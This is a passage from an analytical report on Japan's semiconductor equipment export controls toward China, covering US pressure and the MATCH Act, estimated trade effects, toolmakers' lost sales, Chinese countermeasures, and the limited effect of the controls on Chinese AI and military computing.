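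Four days after the January agreement, Suzuki (2023) predicted in *Why the semiconductor competition between the U.S. and China is significant* that people would remember 7 October, the date of the American rule, as they remember 11 September. In his CSIS essay, he says Japan was most troubled that the United States had used export controls to put pressure on a particular country. He worried that Japan might have to do the same. He also says that Japan tightened controls on South Korea in 2019 "with punitive intent", which contradicts METI's explanation.

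Suzuki concludes that Japan, as an American ally, must support US policy while balancing its own economic interests. He calls the three-country agreement a start but "not very convincing", and thinks an effective export control framework needs 10 to 15 countries. Igata wants fewer overlapping groups. The two aims are compatible because a larger group could replace several small ones, though each new member makes agreement harder.

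### From the December 2024 rule to the MATCH Act

On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment, including machines made abroad. Japan and some other countries were exempt because they already had equivalent controls, as Imamura (今村, 2025) explains in *半導体を巡る米中対立激化、第三国への影響も拡大*, a note from the Asahi Kasei group's research centre. The United States also added 140 Chinese organisations to its trade blacklist, according to Rogowsky, who wrongly dates the rule to 2023.

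CISTEC had asked for this kind of exemption in April 2023, noting that the United States had already given one to Japan and 37 other countries in its sanctions on Russia. Without an exemption, a Japanese company has to work out whether American tools, technology or software went into its product, often with expensive help from US lawyers, even if it turns out not to need a licence. The exemption spares toolmakers much of that work, but it also gives Japan a strong reason to keep its controls close to US controls, because the United States decides what counts as equivalent.

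The Netherlands responded by adding measuring and inspection equipment to its controls from 1 April 2025. ASML would then apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. Japan proposed its own additions in January 2025, covering testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and chips, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025). The timing suggests that Tokyo also wanted to keep control of its licensing decisions.

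These steps didn't satisfy Washington. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that allies were not sufficiently aligned with American controls and must not undermine them by backfilling. According to van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, he threatened unilateral action if countries including Japan and the Netherlands didn't comply. That same year, Washington approved sales of some AI chips to China.

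US senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The bill would give the allies 150 days to show progress in aligning their controls on chipmaking equipment. If they don't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their products through the foreign direct product rule, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026).

The bill also covers maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service machines already installed in Chinese factories, including some that make advanced chips, while American toolmakers can't do so. CISTEC asked METI in 2023 to coordinate with the Dutch government on spare parts and maintenance for equipment already sold.

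On 30 November 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade chief, said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

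Japan has a similar stake in the outcome. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's main targets, and the maintenance clause would affect Tokyo Electron. No public response to the bill from the Japanese government has been found.

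## Costs to Japanese toolmakers and limits on what the controls can achieve

Igata has said little publicly about what the chip controls cost Japanese companies. He came closest in the "Global Chip War" webinar of June 2023, when he discussed private firms' actions. The host, the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation, asked the speakers how to secure a supply of chips, what national chip industries need to thrive, and how to make the most of next-generation chips. None of these questions concerned export controls, so evidence on costs has to come from trade statistics and company accounts.

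His remark to the US panel three weeks earlier about Japanese universities' joint research with Chinese companies is more relevant to what the controls can cover.

### Joint research and military-civil fusion

Igata made the remark in connection with military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry so that each serves the other. Under it, a Chinese company that works with a Japanese laboratory may pass the results to the armed forces, whatever the Japanese researchers intended.

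The October 2022 rule is based on the same worry. In *米国の対中国輸出管理強化について*, a law firm's briefing for Japan's association of toolmakers, Yoshihide Ito (伊藤, 2022) listed military-civil fusion among the reasons Washington regards China as a threat.

Controls on equipment cover little joint research. If a Japanese university and a Chinese company write software that recognises vehicles in drone footage, the 23-item rule doesn't apply, because no machine leaves Japan and the software has nothing to do with making chips. If they worked on a listed deposition machine instead, the university would need a licence to share the design. Other Japanese controls may cover some of the remaining research, but they only work if the university notices that they apply. The Nakasone Peace Institute (2020) found that only a few Japanese universities had adequate systems for managing this risk.

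Closing the channel would also have drawbacks. International joint research, especially with the United States, had strong support at a US-Japan symposium in September 2022, where speakers discussed how to reconcile the two countries' rules without harming academic freedom (Institute for Future Initiatives, 2022). Igata's lab reports no remedy from him. The common list of untrusted organisations in his Quad paper might help, since universities would at least know which partners to avoid.

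### Why sales to China rose after the rule

China was already the largest foreign market for Japanese chipmaking machines before METI acted. Japan exported $19 billion of production machines in 2022, 30% of them to China and Hong Kong, according to Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*. China imported $5.9 billion of such machines from Japan that year, more than from the United States and the Netherlands combined, according to Chinese customs figures in the same paper.

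Hayakawa and colleagues tested whether the rule reduced this trade, using Japan's monthly exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. In effect, they compared the change in exports of chipmaking machines to China after the rule with the change in exports to China of 27 similar kinds of machine that METI had not restricted, such as machines for making blank wafers. They then made the same comparison for the 42 countries and regions where exporters could still use general bulk licences. This accounts for anything that affected all Chinese purchases of machinery or all buyers of Japanese chip machines.

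In their model, a coefficient of *b* means that exports changed by a factor of *e* to the power *b*. For chipmaking machines sold to China, the coefficient was 0.191 between the announcement and the start of the rule, and 0.562 from August 2023. Exports were therefore about 21% higher in the first period and 75% higher in the second than the comparisons would predict. The table converts the other main estimates the same way.

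| Japanese exports | April to July 2023 | From August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Production machines to China | +21% | +75% |
| Production machines to other countries without general bulk licences | −31% | +65% |
| Inspection equipment to China | No clear change | +110% |
| Inspection equipment to other countries without general bulk licences | No clear change | −53% |

The 75% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from roughly 28% to 141%, although the increase held in both of the paper's checks with stricter controls. It is also measured relative to Japan's sales to the 42 countries and regions, which fell over the same months, mainly because Taiwan bought less. That fall makes China's increase look larger.

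The paper's claim that the rule increased exports is too strong. The method controls for changes in China's overall demand for machinery, but not for a surge in its demand for chipmaking machines. If Chinese companies were building many new chip factories in late 2023, the estimated effect of METI's rule would include their orders. A safer reading is that the rule was too narrow to stop a boom.

The product detail supports that reading. Japanese trade statistics put all production machines under a single code, so sales of ordinary etchers can hide the effect of a refused licence for an advanced one. Chinese import statistics divide the machines into ten groups. After the rule took effect, China's imports of Japanese physical vapour deposition machines, which coat wafers with vaporised metal, fell by about two thirds, while its imports of Japanese steppers rose to about five times the expected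 level. China had bought only $77 million of the deposition machines from Japan in 2022, against $390 million of steppers, so the gain far outweighed the loss.

Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that the extra steppers were older models outside the rule, and that Chinese factories may use them to make power chips for electric cars. They suggest that the rise in inspection equipment probably also came from tools outside the rule. The rule's only inspection entry covers tools for extreme ultraviolet masks, and China has little use for those tools because it cannot buy the matching lithography machines.

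Chinese customers also had almost four months' notice of the rule, and the 21% increase before it took effect fits a rush to take delivery. Listed machines could still go to China if METI granted a licence.

Japanese companies may also have backfilled sales that US companies lost in China, but the evidence is weak. In the main estimate, exports of Japanese machines to China rose by about 30% after the October 2022 rule, but the increase was no longer statistically significant in either check, and Chinese import data show no clear change.

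### Chinese competitors and lost sales

Japan's five biggest toolmakers sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment to China in the year to March 2026, 12% less than the year before and their first annual decline, according to a Nikkei count reported in Xinzhixun's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). Sales to China fell 20% at the three that mainly make machines for building circuits on the wafer (Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric).

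China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales reached 50% in the second quarter of 2024, a year after METI issued its rule. It fell to 27% in January to March 2026. That is close to the 30% for all Japanese exports in 2022, though one company's share is not exactly comparable to a national figure.

Export controls explain only part of the decline. When the share dropped to 34.3% in early 2025, Tokyo Electron's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* gave other reasons, saying that some shipments had gone out a quarter early and that investment by newer Chinese customers had passed its peak. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) blamed US export controls for the company's shrinking Chinese orders. Xinzhixun mainly blames Chinese competitors. It notes that China's equipment market was almost unchanged in 2025, at $49.3 billion, so Japanese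 companies were losing sales even though the market had not shrunk.

Chinese toolmakers' share of China's spending on wafer-processing machines rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. Their share rose from 10% to 37% in etching and from 23% to 30% in cleaning. They remained weaker in inspection and in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

These competitors might have grown even without the controls, because China was already subsidising its chip industry. But a factory manager who fears losing access to Japanese machines has a good reason to try a Chinese one, even if it is worse. South Korean buyers reacted similarly after 2019. *Export curbs to damage Japan's chip sector*, a 2023 Chinese state media report by Ma, Wang and colleagues, cited experts who predicted both heavy damage to Japanese toolmakers and a Chinese push for domestic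 technology. The damage has been harder to see than China's push for domestic technology.

Tokyo Electron is thriving. Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026) reported that the company expected operating profit to rise 87% to ¥1.17 trillion because of demand from the AI boom. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, had told Nikkei that equipment for advanced chips would make up for the decline in China. The company can therefore absorb the cost of the controls, though without them it might have had more Chinese orders as well. Smaller toolmakers that sell little to the makers of AI chips are less able to offset lost Chinese sales.

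China's share of sales in a single quarter is also a poor measure of the controls' effect. Lam Research, an American competitor under stricter rules, made 43% of its sales in China in the quarter to September 2025, 26% in the quarter to June 2026 and 35% in the next, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). Lam nevertheless said that US licence rules had reduced its Chinese revenue.

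### Compliance work and American blacklists

Japanese toolmakers had to study export law well before METI wrote its rule. In a December 2022 briefing, Ito explained to them the American regulations, the penalties for breaking them and how to comply. METI's list then required them to apply for licences as well. CISTEC credited the ministry with limiting the burden by listing only machines that were something of a chokepoint, rather than everything a factory might use to make advanced chips.

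That work grew in October 2025, when METI revised its catch-all controls on unlisted goods and divided those goods into two categories, one for items with a high risk of military use, such as certain chip products. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) expected a "profound" effect on Japanese practice. No public estimate of the cost to toolmakers has been found. Hayakawa and colleagues point to lost sales, which are harder to see. Governments don't publish how much trade they block, and companies that can't tell what is restricted may give up sales that METI would have allowed.

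American blacklists reduce Japanese exporters' sales even where Japan has no rule of its own. In *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior*, Jinji, Ito and Matsuura (2025) used Japanese customs data to identify sales to individual Chinese companies, and found that Japanese exports to a company fell significantly when the United States blacklisted it. They could detect this because they tracked individual buyers, whereas Hayakawa and colleagues had only broad product codes.

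Some exporters made up the loss elsewhere. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers’ Exports*, found that Japanese suppliers of Huawei, the Chinese technology company that Washington blacklisted in 2019, later sold more in Japan and the rest of Asia. The shift was strongest among companies that spend heavily on research. Toolmakers also spend heavily on research, but they have fewer other potential buyers because only chip factories can use their products.

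### China's export controls on Japan

China objected to the 23-item rule from the start, and its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, urged Japan to reverse it. In August 2023, shortly after the rule took effect, Beijing began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The timing suggests a response to Japan's rule, but the American and Dutch controls gave China just as much reason to act.

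The 2026 measures are much harsher. On 6 January China banned exports to Japan of dual-use items (civilian goods with military uses) if the buyer or the use would strengthen Japan's military. Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan* warned that Japanese chip companies, carmakers and defence firms might suffer. On 24 February China's commerce ministry put 20 Japanese organisations on a control list and 20 on a watch list. The state-run Global Times reported in *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) that the ministry listed 40 more on 29 June.

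The watch list includes Subaru and the electronics company TDK. To sell dual-use goods to a listed company, a Chinese exporter must apply for an individual licence, submit a risk assessment and promise that the goods will not be used for military purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities*. The watch list resembles the common list of untrusted organisations that Igata recommended to the Quad countries, but it names Japanese organisations.

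Chinese shipments to Japan of several critical minerals, mostly those used by the defence industry, have stalled, according to Chinese trade data cited in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked the United States to press China to ease its curbs on rare earths, as a shortage of yttrium loomed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

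Not all of this is a cost of the chip controls. China Daily's *Export curbs issued against Japanese entities with military connections* presents the measures as a response to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks in November 2025, which hinted at military intervention in the Taiwan Strait. China might well have imposed them even if Japan had never restricted exports of chipmaking machines.

The dispute still tests Igata's 2021 proposal that Japan and its partners warn China they would withhold equipment if it used economic coercion. Japan had already restricted the most advanced machines, so it had less left to withhold. It could in principle have threatened to withhold the rest, a trade worth well over a trillion yen a year, at great cost to its own toolmakers. Its publicly known response was an appeal to Washington.

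### Chipmaking, AI and military computing

The controls most directly affect China's production of advanced chips. They affect its AI less directly, and their effect on the Chinese armed forces is the hardest to establish.

The Tom's Hardware article *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* predicted in 2023 that the combined American, Dutch and Japanese controls would make it nearly impossible for SMIC to expand its production of 14-nanometre chips. Chinese factories still bought about four fifths of their wafer-processing equipment, by value, from foreign companies in 2025, so losing access could hold a factory back. But their dependence on foreign equipment is shrinking, and the figure covers machines for every kind of chip, so it doesn't show how much advanced production has slowed.

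Japan's contribution is even harder to isolate because the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines, the American rule and Japan's list all affect the same factories.

A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily weaken Chinese AI, because Chinese companies have learned to get more out of the chips they have. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that ran on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that US rules then allowed. They argue that more efficient software has eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect, and that Chinese laboratories have also used restricted chips. The efficiency argument is weaker than it seems, because American companies can apply the same techniques to more powerful chips. The use of restricted chips is a more serious problem, because controls on chipmaking machines affect only the chips China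 makes, not those it obtains from abroad.

The United States has itself opened that route by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200. Blocking the sale of an etching machine slows a Chinese factory for years, whereas a shipment of H200s gives a Chinese AI company more computing power within weeks. The H200 sales might help keep Chinese chipmakers behind by taking orders from them, but they work against the aim of restraining Chinese AI. They also divide the costs unevenly, because Japanese toolmakers give up sales to protect a lead in computing while Nvidia can sell chips that narrow it. Hayakawa and colleagues ask whether the policy is worthwhile if Japan's most competitive firms pay for it, and the H200 decision makes that question harder for Tokyo to answer.

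Armed forces buy only a small fraction of the world's chips, so a national shortage need not leave the military short. A government that controls allocation can supply its military first and make commercial AI companies wait. Military-civil fusion makes this easier, because the armed forces can use a private company's models or data centre.

The controls could still matter if future military AI needs more advanced chips than China can make or buy. For smaller systems, such as software that guides a drone, the number of advanced chips is unlikely to be the main constraint. Skilled researchers and good methods matter more for these systems, and a Chinese company can get both through the university partnerships that worried Igata.
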